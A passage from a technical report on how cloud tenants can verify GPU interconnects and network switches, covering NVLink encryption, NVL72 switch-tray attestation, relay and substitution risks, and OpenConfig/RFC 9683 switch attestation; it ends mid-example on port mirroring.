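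In the other design, the GPUs negotiate a key between themselves through the switches. Each GPU then has to know that its partner is the particular GPU assigned to the same VM. A certificate showing that the partner is a genuine NVIDIA GPU would not be enough. Suppose the operator owns a third GPU, M, and changes the routing so that A1 reaches M when it tries to reach A2. M is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware, so it has a valid certificate. A1 agrees on a key with M, and M agrees on another with A2. An ordinary program on M could then read whatever arrives in its memory and copy it to A2.

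A tenant trying to check which design it has can attest every GPU in its VM and confirm that there are as many as it rented. It can also have A1 send a random pattern over NVLink and read the pattern back from A2 through the driver. This would detect the simple routing fault, but not M, which would pass the pattern along. As far as NVIDIA's public documents show, no signed report lists which GPUs share a link key. The tenant can trust NVIDIA to have designed the key exchange properly, which is probably reasonable, but it cannot verify the peer's identity itself.

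Blackwell meets the SL5 draft's requirement for encryption on accelerator links. The draft also requires authentication without the host's help, but outsiders can't judge whether Blackwell meets that requirement unless NVIDIA publishes the key exchange.

### What encryption leaves open

The operator can still see how much data each GPU sends and when, as on any encrypted network. Monitoring tools use the same limited interface to the switches as Fabric Manager, and these tools probably show traffic counts for each port.

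Such counts can reveal the approximate size of a model. GPUs commonly combine gradients by passing pieces around a ring, and each of *n* GPUs then sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradient, or 1.5 times with four GPUs. If the operator sees each of the four send 24 GB in every training step, the gradient is about 16 GB. At two bytes per number, the model has about 8 billion parameters. Real jobs also send other data, which makes the estimate rougher. The traffic pattern may also reveal the length of each step and how the developer has split the model across GPUs.

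Switch attestation would do little to keep traffic counts from the operator. Genuine firmware normally counts traffic, so the operator can still read the counts from a switch that passes attestation. Evidence about routing could at most show tenant A that its packets, and the patterns in them, don't reach tenant B.

Attestation can't guarantee availability either, because it can't stop the operator from resetting a switch, disabling a link, turning off a partition or cutting the power. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks from the threats that confidential mode defends against. Signed routing tables would still help after a failure. If a job stops for six hours and the tables show that somebody changed a route just before, the tenant has a much better case for a refund.

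Sophisticated physical attacks are also out of scope. Even so, a wiretap on NVLink should capture only encrypted data on a Blackwell server, whereas it would expose readable gradients on a Hopper server.

### Switches that add up gradients

Switch evidence would matter most if the switch had to read the data, as NVSwitches do when they use a feature called NVLink SHARP. Normally the GPUs add up the gradients themselves. With NVLink SHARP, a GPU requests the sum of the values stored at a special shared address. The switch fetches the value from each GPU, adds them and returns only the total.

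With eight GPUs in a ring, each sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient. If the switch adds the gradients and distributes the result instead, each GPU sends only about 1.125 times that size.

But a switch cannot add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM unless it decrypts them first. If two GPUs hold 3 and 5, encryption turns each number into bits that look random, and adding those bits gives a meaningless result. The switch would therefore need the keys and would hold readable gradients, so the tenant would have good reason to demand the kind of switch report that Hopper servers provide. Multicast, which sends one GPU's data to several others, has a milder form of the problem. A switch can copy encrypted data without decrypting it, but every receiver needs the same key.

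NVLink SHARP depends on the multicast functions in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. According to NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide, these functions return a "not supported" error in single-GPU confidential mode and in Protected PCIe mode. The guide has no entry for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode.

The only direct statement about Blackwell comes from a weak source, a machine-written news item on gentic.news titled *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*. It describes a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda. According to the item, confidential mode on Blackwell doesn't support multicast, and performance dropped by 61% when Verda ran Qwen3.5 397B, a large language model, with the serving program SGLang.

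In NVIDIA's own benchmark on an HGX B300, also with SGLang and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, confidential mode reduced throughput by much less, only 1.0% to 7.5%. However, the baseline ran without SGLang's *enable-symm-mem* option, which allows faster exchanges between GPUs, including ones that can use multicast. Both results could therefore be right, because confidential mode may reduce throughput much more when the baseline server uses multicast.

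In-switch addition most likely does not work in Blackwell's confidential mode today. A tenant can check this for its own VM by querying the driver for a device attribute, named in NVIDIA's *Multicast Object Management*, that shows whether a GPU supports multicast. If the GPU doesn't support it, the tenant's training software has to add up gradients on the GPUs, which is slower but keeps readable data out of the switches. If the GPU does support it in confidential mode, the tenant should ask where the keys are. Yin and Wang didn't test any operations that combine data across GPUs, so their 510 GB/s for a simple copy may overstate how well training would run.

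### Ways to close the gap

Yin and Wang briefly describe three remedies. The first is to move Fabric Manager into a service VM that can attest to its own software. OpenNebula's design already has a service VM, so the operator would have to turn it into a confidential VM and give tenants a way to request its evidence. NVLSM would have to move in too, since it writes the switch tables. The service VM would also need sole control of the bridge. Otherwise the tenant could receive a report showing no problems with one copy of Fabric Manager while the operator changed the switches from outside the VM.

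The second proposed remedy, signed routing state, gets closer to what the tenant wants to know. A signature from the switch would be best, because it would cover the tables in use regardless of which program wrote them. A signature from Fabric Manager would cover only the tables that program recorded as installed. Either way, the tenant would need fresh evidence after every routing change, and the operator would need to hide the entries that belong to other customers. A server with eight GPUs has few enough routes that a short program could check a tenant's share of them.

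The third is a longer-term hope, in which Yin and Wang suggest a mechanism like TDISP for the fabric. TDISP is a standard that lets a confidential VM authenticate a PCIe device and then exchange data with it directly, without a bounce buffer. The NVSwitches in a B300 are not PCIe devices, so TDISP could not cover them as it stands.

For now, they recommend that providers show tenants their partition's identity, the fabric's health and the GPUs' state, and disclose that tenants must still trust the operator's control software. A provider could do this now. A tenant worried about its neighbors can also rent all eight GPUs, which removes other customers from the NVSwitches, though the operator still controls the switches.

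## NVL72 racks: switch evidence behind the operator's management network

A tenant on a shared B300 server gets no report from any switch. The switches in the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's rack-sized Blackwell system, do sign reports about their firmware, and NVIDIA publishes most of what a customer would need to check those reports. Getting a report is harder, because requests go through management ports that the operator controls and NVIDIA documents no separate route for a tenant.

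An NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs over NVLink, so a training job can use them much as it would use the eight GPUs in an ordinary server. The rack has nine switch trays, separate from the trays that hold the GPUs and CPUs. Each switch tray holds two NVSwitch chips, and every GPU has a link to all eighteen chips. If a tenant rents a whole rack, all of its switches carry the tenant's NVLink traffic, so the tenant doesn't have to guess which ones do. The developer with 2,048 GPUs would need 29 of these racks, with a total of 261 switch trays.

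### What a switch tray can sign

Each tray is a small computer. Its CPU starts from firmware called UEFI and then runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system for these switches. A management controller monitors the hardware and installs firmware. There is also an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. In the March 2026 edition of its attestation manual, NVIDIA lists five attesting entities:

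| Attesting entity | What it measures | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust for the FPGA | The file that defines the FPGA's circuits | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust for the CPU's firmware | The UEFI program | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust for the NVSwitch | The NVSwitch firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| The CPU's TPM | The NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings | Signed TPM quote |

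The devices that use SPDM are external roots of trust, which are security chips separate from the components they measure. Each component keeps two copies of its firmware in flash memory. The root of trust reports on both copies and on its own firmware, so a change to the spare copy also shows up in the report.

The tray has two NVSwitches, and the request interfaces list a root of trust for each. A full check therefore takes six signed reports per tray, which is 54 per rack and 1,566 for the developer's 29 racks.

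NVIDIA signs the reference values for the SPDM reports, so a tenant can check the reports on its own machine without asking the operator which values are correct. Both NVSwitches share one set of values because they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. The values also assume that both flash copies match. A tray can therefore fail the comparison during an update even if nobody has tampered with it, so a tenant should request new reports before accusing anyone.

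The TPM's evidence is harder to use. A TPM stores boot measurements in numbered registers called PCRs. In the manual's December edition, NVIDIA (2025) listed eight PCRs and offered reference values for two. PCR0 covers the core UEFI code, and PCR7 covers the Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signatures the boot software must carry. PCR4, which holds the bootloader measurements, has no reference value.

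PCR7 partly makes up for this. If Secure Boot is on and accepts only the expected signers, the tray should reject a bootloader that an intruder wrote. But an old bootloader with a known flaw can still have a valid signature, and PCR7 may not reveal the difference. A tenant could compare PCR4 across all the trays that supposedly run the same NVOS release and ask about any that differ. That would find one odd tray among 261, but not a problem they all share. The listed measurements also stop at the bootloaders, so they don't cover the rest of NVOS or anything an administrator changes after boot.

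### Two ways to request a report

The management controller offers Redfish, a standard web interface for administering data center hardware. A request for SPDM reports takes six steps.

1. The caller connects to the controller's dedicated Ethernet port and logs in.
2. The caller asks for the list of components. The reply contains five names: the roots of trust for the controller, the CPU firmware, the FPGA and each of the two NVSwitches.
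3. For each component, the caller fetches the certificate chain in slot 0, which leads up to an NVIDIA certificate authority.
4. The caller requests signed measurements. The request includes a nonce that the caller has generated, the slot number and a code that asks for every measurement.
5. The controller starts a background task and queries the root of trust over SPDM. The caller checks a status address until the task finishes.
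6. The caller downloads the signed result.

The second route is NVUE, NVOS's own interface, which an administrator can use from a command line or a web API. It returns the same SPDM reports and is the only way to get TPM quotes. To get a quote, the caller gives NVOS a nonce and a list of PCRs, then retrieves the quote and the signing key's certificate.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the trays leave the factory with that key in the TPM. The key's certificate chain runs from an NVIDIA root through one certificate authority for TPM identities and another for the specific factory. The TPM's manufacturer certifies a separate decryption-only key, which a verifier can use to test whether it is dealing with that TPM.

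The two routes compare as follows:

| | Redfish | NVUE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the caller connects | One port on the management controller | Two ports on the tray's CPU |
| Login | Required | Required |
| SPDM reports | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce for SPDM reports | The caller supplies it | Optional; without one, the management controller generates it |
| TPM quotes | No | Yes, with the caller's nonce |

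If an operator's script leaves out the optional nonce, the tray still returns a properly signed report, but the tenant can't tell how old the report is.

These logins also let their holder reset the tray, update its firmware and change passwords. NVIDIA wrote the management controller's manual for network administrators. The design separates management from the tray's other control functions because some cloud providers require it. Few operators would give such a login to a customer, least of all one that shares the rack. An account that could only request measurements would be safer, but the operator would still have to let the customer into the management network.

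NVIDIA designs its software for operators on the assumption that only they have this access. One such program, NICo, prepares bare-metal machines for customers and manages the Redfish usernames and passwords. NVIDIA's first design principle for NICo is that "the machine is untrustworthy". Operators reasonably distrust the software on a rented machine because a customer chose it.

### If the operator forwards the tenant's nonce

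Suppose an operator offers to make the requests for a tenant that rents rack 12. The tenant generates 54 nonces, one for each report, and uploads them. The operator's software logs in to the rack's nine switch trays, submits the nonces and returns 54 signed reports with their certificates.

The tenant can check much of this without trusting the operator. The certificates and nonces show that genuine NVIDIA trays signed the reports after the tenant generated the nonces. The tenant can also identify the firmware version by finding which of NVIDIA's published releases matches the measurements.

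Counting keys also helps. Each root of trust has its own key, so the eighteen NVSwitch reports should come with eighteen different keys. With this check, an operator can't pass off nine queries of one clean tray as a whole rack.

But the tenant can't tell which trays signed the reports, and the reports don't cover the trays' settings or anything installed after the check. If a report arrives two days late with a note that the tray was busy, the note may be true, or someone may have spent those two days removing evidence of tampering. A deadline helps, although someone could still finish a quick cleanup before it.

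### Relay and substitution: two identical trays

In a relay and substitution attack, someone passes off genuine evidence from one device as evidence about another. Suppose tray P, in rack 12, carries the tenant's traffic and runs an old NVSwitch release with a flaw that an intruder is exploiting. Tray Q, in rack 40, is the same model but runs the latest release.

The tenant sends a nonce for tray P. The operator's software, or an intruder who controls it, relays the nonce to tray Q, which signs it along with its own measurements. The software then returns tray Q's result under tray P's name. The report passes because the certificate is genuine, the nonce is correct and the firmware is up to date. The nonce doesn't reveal the substitution because it protects against old answers, and tray Q's answer is new.

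The two trays have different keys and serial numbers. However, NVIDIA leaves serial numbers and other device-specific values out of the reference values, because one set has to match every tray of a model. To tell P from Q, the tenant needs a separate record of which keys belong in rack 12, from someone other than the operator.

The tenant could record all the keys on the day it takes over the racks and treat any later change as an alarm. This would catch an operator that starts cheating after that day, but not one that sent the tenant to tray Q from the beginning. Repairs would also set off false alarms, because a replacement tray has new keys.

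An independent auditor could do better by walking to rack 12, plugging a laptop into tray P's management port and writing down the keys. But the operator could later move the audited tray to a storeroom, put another in its place and keep sending requests to the original. Response times won't reveal the swap, because the longer trip adds only microseconds and the length of a background task on a management controller surely varies by much more.

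The attack also works on part of a tray. A different chip signs each of the six reports, and the checks described so far don't show that all six chips are in the same tray. An operator could take five reports from tray P and the NVSwitch report from tray Q.

An intruder might do this without the operator's help. An outside verifier deals only with the management controller and can't see how the controller gathers the measurements. An intruder who had taken over tray P's running controller and had a login for tray Q could fetch the NVSwitch report from tray Q. The controller's own report might still look normal, because it covers the firmware image in flash and not the intruder's changes in memory.

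On Hopper servers, the topology check detects this kind of swap because each GPU signs a list of the switches connected to it. The same method would suit an NVL72 rack. If every GPU in rack 12 signed a list of the eighteen NVSwitches connected to it, tray Q's chips would not be on the list. NVIDIA's published procedure for checking a switch tray does not include this step.

The damage tray P could do depends on whether the GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks on October 21, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google Cloud extended its support to instances on the GB300 version of the rack.

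If NVLink encryption works on the racks as it does on the smaller servers, a bad switch tray in a rack that uses encryption can interrupt training and count packets but can't read gradients. A tenant whose rack runs without confidential mode should assume the switches can read everything and push much harder for switch evidence.

### Out-of-band attestation

NVIDIA's engineers know about the problem with trays P and Q. At the Confidential Computing Summit on June 23, 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who both work on attestation or confidential computing at NVIDIA, gave a talk on extending attestation from single GPUs to whole racks. Their abstract lists difficulties that NVIDIA has run into, including "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks". It also mentions inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for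 attestation policies. It presents these as open problems for the industry to work on together, so a tenant can't assume that NVIDIA has already solved them.

Nertney and Gilson describe NVIDIA's original attestation method, built for Hopper GPUs, as in-band. The request travels through software running on the machine, as when the driver in a tenant's VM queries the GPUs. They name out-of-band attestation as one of the new modes, in which the request travels through the management controller and the management network. This mode works even if the machine's operating system has crashed or an attacker controls it. Attestation through the Redfish interface on the GB200 switch tray is an example.

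Out-of-band attestation suits operators well because they can check thousands of machines without installing anything on them or trusting software that a customer picked. The drawback for the tenant is that requests move from a channel it controls to one the operator controls. In an NVL72 rack there may be little choice, because the switch trays are separate machines on which the tenant runs no software, and its VM lacks the kind of PCIe connection that a Hopper VM has to its NVSwitches.

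NVIDIA could combine the two methods. The operator could deliver the switch reports out-of-band, while the tenant's GPUs supplied a signed list of their neighbors in-band. The tenant could then match the reports against the list from its own GPUs, so it would matter much less who held the passwords. NVIDIA would have to build this, because the GPUs need a trustworthy way to learn which switches they are connected to.

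### Vera Rubin NVL72

Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds the Grace Blackwell racks. In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced it as the first rack-scale platform with the company's confidential computing, protecting data across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA's product page describes a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the interconnects. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on its high-speed links and provides hardware-level attestation.

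The most concrete change for the switches is which chip signs the firmware report. On a GB200 tray, a neighboring security chip signs the report on the NVSwitch firmware. The device list in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now includes the NVLink 6 switch chip itself, alongside the external roots of trust, which suggests that the new chip holds its own key. If so, an attacker with a soldering iron would find it harder to separate the signing component from the one that moves the data.

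Vera Rubin doesn't seem to change who can request switch evidence. The list covers SPDM over MCTP, a protocol for management messages between components, and on the GB200 tray the management controller collects such messages. If Vera Rubin works the same way, the tenant still can't reach the management port to request the evidence.

NVIDIA also advertises computing inside the NVLink 6 switch to speed up collective operations, in which GPUs combine data such as gradients. If this feature works in Vera Rubin's confidential mode, the switches hold readable gradients, and a tenant needs reports from them as much as from the GPUs. Switch reports matter less if confidential mode turns the feature off, as it apparently does on Blackwell servers.

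NVIDIA's public material doesn't settle this. Nertney and Gilson's abstract groups NVSwitches with the GPUs and CPUs that have to be attested as one trusted system. That may mean NVIDIA now counts the switches among the parts a tenant must trust. For eight-GPU Blackwell servers, NVIDIA says encryption removes the switches from those parts.

### Who receives the evidence

NVIDIA's public documents from 2026 describe no way for a tenant's confidential VM to get evidence from the switch trays. In the attestation manual's procedure, the evidence goes to whoever can log in on the management ports. NVIDIA's August 2026 index of attestation tools covers GPUs and Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode in which the VM collects switch reports itself, but lists no guide for NVL72 racks. In the January announcement and on the product page, NVIDIA promises protection for the whole rack but doesn't mention who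 gets a switch's report.

As far as public documents show, only the operator receives the switch evidence. NVIDIA may well give its largest customers more under private contracts, and a developer that rents 29 racks has the bargaining power to ask for this.

The best opportunity for such a request is Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched in October along with the extension to Grace Blackwell racks. Sina says it lets frontier model developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers someone else owns, while managing the software themselves. It has no hypervisor. NVIDIA promises on its product page that model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves" and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

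How much a tenant with whole racks can learn about its switches depends on what "the environment" includes. If it includes the switch trays and their management ports, the tenant can use Redfish and NVUE directly, choose its own nonces and change the administrator passwords. It would then know the trays' settings because it had set them itself. If the environment includes only the trays with GPUs and CPUs, the tenant learns nothing more about its switches.

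Operators will probably want to keep control of the network, judging by existing bare-metal services. Lambda, a cloud company, gives its bare-metal customers access to the server's TPM so they can attest the machine. But it configures the BlueField cards, the processors that handle networking and other infrastructure tasks, so that the customer's operating system can't reach them. This is sensible for a network with many customers, but it means that a tenant with good evidence about its servers still has none about the network. A tenant negotiating for Confidential Bare Metal should ask who holds the passwords for the switch trays and have the answer written into the contract.

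### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has one attestation service that tenants can sign up for themselves, called Fleet Intelligence. It monitors data center GPUs and CPUs and is free for GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each machine with GPUs. The agent streams temperatures, power use, errors and similar data to NVIDIA, which displays them on a dashboard.

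On Blackwell and Vera Rubin machines, the agent also collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. Hopper machines get the monitoring without the attestation.

The service attests only GPUs. Its data about NVLink and the network are health readings, not signed evidence. A customer also can't add a switch tray as another machine, because the tray has no GPUs and, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the agent should refuse to enroll a machine without them.

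Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on machines that are not in confidential mode, so the tenants who care most about secrecy, those in confidential VMs, have to use NVIDIA's other tools. Fleet Intelligence is mainly useful for noticing that a GPU has the wrong firmware, and much less useful for deciding whether to release the keys to a model.

Some of its features would be useful in a service that covered switches. Tenants and cloud providers have separate accounts, and each sets its own alert rules. Since version 1.5, a customer can request an inventory report as a PDF signed by NVIDIA, which an operator could pass on but couldn't forge. By version 1.8, the service had an out-of-band collector, which reads the state of some firmware components without going through the agent.

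If NVIDIA pointed that collector at the switch trays, it could give tenants a signed verdict on the trays' firmware without giving them a login. The operator would still run the management network between the collector and the trays, so it could redirect a request meant for tray P to tray Q. NVIDIA would be better able than any tenant to notice this, since it certified both trays' keys and could record which rack each tray first reported from.

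## Ethernet and InfiniBand switches: attestation built for the owner

Traffic between servers and racks crosses leaf and spine switches, which use either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers and AI clusters. Network operators and standards bodies have published complete procedures for checking the identity and boot software of these switches, and some manufacturers now support them. The procedures let a company check switches it owns, but a tenant could also use the evidence if the operator passed it on with the right certificates.

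### How an owner enrolls and checks a switch

OpenConfig is a group of network operators that publishes common interfaces for managing equipment from different manufacturers. Two of these interfaces deal with attestation. The owner uses enrollz to establish a switch's identity and give it certificates, and attestz to collect signed boot measurements. OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* describes both workflows and provides for only one verifier, the owner.

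A switch has one or more control cards, each with its own CPU and TPM. Before shipping the switch, the manufacturer normally puts two keys in each TPM and signs a certificate for each key. The initial attestation key, or IAK, signs TPM quotes. The identity key, or IDevID, proves which device is at the other end of a connection.

Ownership matters even before enrollment. Cisco's *Deploy Router Using Bootz* describes how a new router gets its first software and settings. A server supplies an ownership voucher, which the process uses to validate the device and establish who owns it. Enrollment and attestation then run as follows:

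| Step | What happens | Where the design assumes the verifier is the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the certificates | The enrollment service asks the switch for both manufacturer-issued certificates | The service belongs to the owner's internal infrastructure |
| Check the identity | The service verifies the manufacturer's signatures, checks that both certificates have the same serial number, and compares the identity with the one it expects | The owner knows which switches it bought |
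| Install new certificates | The owner's certificate authority signs new certificates for the same two keys, and the switch stores them | No other certificate authority takes part |
| Request a quote | The attestation service sends a nonce and a list of TPM registers; the switch returns their values, a signed quote and the owner-issued certificate | The switch answers only a caller it can authenticate as the owner |
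| Check the quote | The service verifies the certificate and signature, then compares the register values with the expected ones | The owner's root certificate anchors the check, and the owner's database holds the expected values |
| Act on the result | The service records a pass and gives the card its working credentials | The owner is the relying party |

A tenant could repeat most of the checking on its own computer, but it can't get the switch to respond to an attestation request. OpenConfig's *enrollz_and_attestz*, a test plan for switches, requires a request to fail if the switch cannot authenticate the owner. The attestation service also shares a network port with the services that configure and operate the switch, so operators have good reason to block outsiders from reaching it.

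The expected values are easier to share. OpenConfig wants the manufacturer to calculate them once for each software release and deliver them in a signed file. The operator could forward that file to a tenant, and the signature would reveal any changes. Checking a switch would then require little more than comparing a few hashes.

A tenant should ask for a quote from every control card. If a switch has two, the standby card takes over when the active one fails, so a tenant that has checked only the active card may come to rely on one it has never checked. The owner can't connect to the standby card directly. The active card tests the standby card's identity key with its own nonce, then passes the owner's requests along.

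### Who signed the certificate

Operators have sensible reasons to issue their own certificates. OpenConfig points out that the owner then decides when the certificates expire and when to revoke them, and doesn't depend on the manufacturer's certificate authority each time it checks a switch. A company with switches from several manufacturers can also use one root certificate for all of them.

These certificates are much less useful to a tenant. An operator that wants to hide altered software on spine switch 7 can create a key on a laptop and have its own certificate authority certify that key as switch 7's attestation key. When the tenant's nonce arrives, the laptop signs a fake quote that contains the nonce and the manufacturer's expected register values. The quote passes every check in the attestation workflow, even though no TPM produced it.

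The operator can't fake switch 7's quote with the laptop's key if the certificate must come from the manufacturer, because the manufacturer won't certify that key. The operator would have to extract the key from a genuine TPM or get a clean switch to answer in place of switch 7. A chain that ends at the operator shows only that the operator vouches for the key, while one that ends at the manufacturer shows that a genuine device signed the quote, assuming the manufacturer certifies only keys inside its TPMs.

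After enrollment, the tenant can still verify a quote with the manufacturer's certificate, because the owner-issued certificate covers the same attestation key. OpenConfig's test plan requires that a factory reset delete the owner's certificates and leave the manufacturer's in place.

The tenant does have to ask the operator for the manufacturer's certificates. In the March 2025 version of OpenConfig's attestation interface, the switch's reply has fields for the owner-issued certificates but none for the manufacturer's. The operator can get the manufacturer's certificates with an enrollment call named GetIakCert, described in the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, and forward them to the tenant.

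A manufacturer's certificate identifies a switch by serial number but doesn't show who owns it. If the operator also signs a certificate for the switch, it claims the switch as its own and will find that harder to deny in a later dispute.

Revocation is another reason to insist on the manufacturer's certificate. If a flaw exposes the keys in a batch of switches, the manufacturer can revoke its certificates for those keys, but the operator's certificates for them remain valid until the operator revokes them too. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, similarly has separate certificate chains for its creator and its owner. According to its documentation, hosted by Open Se Cura, the owner is expected to keep a register that links the two chains and use it to act on the creator's revocations. A tenant that sees only the owner's chain has to trust the owner to do this.

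### Switches without a manufacturer's certificate

For switches that ship without manufacturer-issued certificates for these keys, OpenConfig relies on the TPM's endorsement key, which can decrypt messages but not sign quotes. The manufacturer gives the owner a list of endorsement keys by serial number. The owner generates a secret and encrypts it so that only the right TPM can decrypt it. The TPM then uses the secret to compute an authentication code (HMAC) over its attestation key. A correct code shows the owner that the attestation key is in that TPM.

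A record of this exchange would not convince a tenant, because anyone who knows the secret can compute the code, and the owner generated the secret. The tenant would need to repeat the exchange with a secret of its own. The operator could relay the messages without learning that secret. But the tenant would have to get the endorsement key from the manufacturer, because the operator could supply one from the laptop instead.

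Fedorkow and colleagues say owners may also create a separate local attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't cover this key, so a tenant can't use that certificate to verify the key's quotes. But the original attestation key can certify the local one, and a tenant should ask for proof that it did.

An unfinished draft from the Open Compute Project would give tenants a more direct role. It would let one device have certificates from several issuers, and whoever requests evidence would choose which certificate comes with it. In one example, a tenant leases a device from a data center operator and issues its own certificate for one of the device's keys. The device derives that key partly from the owner's configuration and a hash of its first updatable firmware. If either changes, the device derives a different key and the tenant's certificate no longer matches. The certificate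 works again if someone restores the old configuration and firmware.

This would suit a switch that serves one tenant. On a spine switch with forty tenants, the switch or some other service would have to store forty certificates, and each tenant would still need the manufacturer's help to confirm that the key was genuine when issuing its certificate. The configuration used to derive the key is also unlikely to include routing rules, which change while the switch is running. The draft's section on confidential computing is still empty.

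### What RFC 9683 expects of the verifier

Like OpenConfig, RFC 9683 (Fedorkow and colleagues) focuses on the owner. It applies remote attestation to network equipment. The verifier might be a network management station, which an operator uses to supervise its devices, and the relying party is ultimately a network administrator. The RFC does not specify how the verifier passes its result to the relying party. When the operator runs the verifier, this is the step that matters most to a tenant.

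They also leave several judgments to the owner. Attestation can show that a known software package is running unaltered, but the owner has to decide whether it is the right package. The owner may take reference values from the manufacturer, a third party or a system it already considers good. A tenant that accepts the operator's reference values also accepts those decisions.

The owner should also protect the switch physically. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original. Physical protection is reasonable advice for a company guarding its own equipment, but a tenant who suspects the operator can't rely on it, because the operator is in charge of that protection.

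RFC 9683 addresses relay and substitution if the verifier has its own connection to the switch. The switch first uses its identity key to open an encrypted session, which shows the verifier that it has reached the device with the expected serial number. The quote must then come with an attestation certificate that has the same serial number and is signed by the same manufacturer. A compromised switch can't pass off a clean switch's quote as its own because the serial numbers would differ.

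When the operator relays the evidence, the encrypted session ends at the operator's software, so the tenant can identify the switch only by the serial number in the attestation certificate. The operator could commit by contract to a list of serial numbers. That would stop it from substituting an unlisted switch, but would not show which listed switches carry the tenant's packets, a problem for path attestation.

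Fedorkow and colleagues also have the verifier set a deadline for replies and treat evidence that arrives after it as stale. A tenant whose operator relays its requests could write the same rule into their contract.

### Central verifiers and neighboring switches

RFC 9683 describes a centralized arrangement, in which one trusted verifier checks many devices, and a peer-to-peer arrangement, in which two routers check each other before they establish trust. Each router sends the other a nonce and checks the quote it gets back. Without a central authority, each router has to carry signed reference values for its own software, trusted root certificates, and possibly a separate policy for each potential peer. Extensions to existing link protocols could carry all this over the link between the routers.

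The peer-to-peer arrangement could be useful to tenants because a tenant's server is also a neighbor of a leaf switch. If the server could request attestation evidence from the leaf over the cable that connects them, the tenant wouldn't need access to the management network. Fedorkow and colleagues don't propose this, and they leave the details of peer-to-peer operation out of scope. The server could also check only the leaf directly. The spine's neighbors are other switches, so a leaf would have to verify the spine under a policy the operator wrote, unless it forwarded the spine's evidence to the tenant.

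### Privacy and access

RFC 9683 (Fedorkow et al.) calls for a switch to disclose its identity, boot configuration and measurements to its administrator, so that the administrator can be sure what the device is doing. The design doesn't hide which device signed a quote, since network equipment generally doesn't raise the privacy concerns that a personal laptop does. This also helps a tenant, because the certificate must include the device's serial number.

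Attestation records are unlikely to reveal much about the people using a network, but they do reveal software versions, so the administrator may want to keep them confidential from outsiders.

RFC 9684, the IETF standard that defines the data format for requesting quotes, is stricter than the IETF's RFC 9683. It recommends that switches refuse all attestation requests by default and answer only authorized verifiers. It also warns that a request for a large volume of boot logs could use up enough of a switch's resources to disrupt service.

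The same document does provide access controls that can restrict a user to a chosen set of operations, so an operator could give a tenant an account that can only request quotes. The operator should also limit how often the tenant can request them.

### Arista's Ethernet switches

In an April 2026 notice from Arista, a large manufacturer of Ethernet switches, Mahabaleshwar (2026) explains that the enrollz and attestz services let an owner verify a switch's TPM identity, replace owner certificates and inspect the TPM's registers for signs of tampering. OpenConfig's interfaces are still developing; the Bazel Central Registry's *openconfig_attestz* (2026) lists a new version of the code from October 20.

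A tenant doesn't get access to a switch just because the switch supports attestation. According to Arista's *EOS mTLS Configuration*, a switch by default trusts only client certificates signed by Arista. To use its own certificates, the operator has to set up a certificate authority and import that authority's certificates into the switches. A tenant's software could connect only if the operator gave it a certificate the switch trusts. The tenant could instead send the operator a nonce and ask for the quote and the manufacturer's certificate in return, which would work nearly as well.

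### NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches

NVIDIA already provides commands that would make such a handover easy. NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* covers InfiniBand switches that run NVOS, the operating system that also runs on NVL72 switch trays. An administrator supplies a list of TPM registers and a nonce of up to 512 bits, and the switch generates a signed quote. The administrator can then upload four files to another machine:

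- the manufacturer-issued attestation certificate
- the owner-issued attestation certificate, if there is one
- the quote and its signature
- the boot log, which lists the measurements behind the register values

An operator could generate the quote with a tenant's nonce and send these files straight to the tenant's server. The tenant would need the first certificate, the quote, the log and reference values for the NVOS release. The certificate chain probably leads to NVIDIA's root, as NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes for NVL72 switch trays, but a tenant should confirm this before relying on it.

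The boot log is useful when a quote fails, because the tenant can't tell from a wrong register value which component changed. The tenant can recompute the register from the log one entry at a time. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete, and the tenant can look for the entry that differs from the reference.

InfiniBand switches may provide narrower evidence than an NVL72 tray. NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026) lists only the TPM for InfiniBand switches, while NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2025) lists both the TPM and SPDM for NVLink switches. On the trays, SPDM provides the signed report on the switching chip's firmware. An InfiniBand tenant may have no equivalent unless the switch's CPU measures the switching chip's firmware into the TPM during boot.

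In an InfiniBand network, as on Blackwell servers, a subnet manager writes the routes into the switches. It often runs on a separate server, which a switch's TPM quote doesn't cover, so someone who controlled the subnet manager could redirect a tenant's packets even if every switch booted correctly.

### A clean quote from a switch that copies traffic

An operator can also misuse a switch without changing its software or routes. The ordinary software on many switches includes port mirroring, which copies the packets on one port to another port, where a machine records them. Network engineers often use it for troubleshooting.

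In this example, a tenant's server has one 400-gigabit connection, to port 17 of a leaf switch. A recording machine is connected to port 60.

1. At 9:00, the switch boots the manufacturer's current software, and the boot code records its measurements in the TPM.
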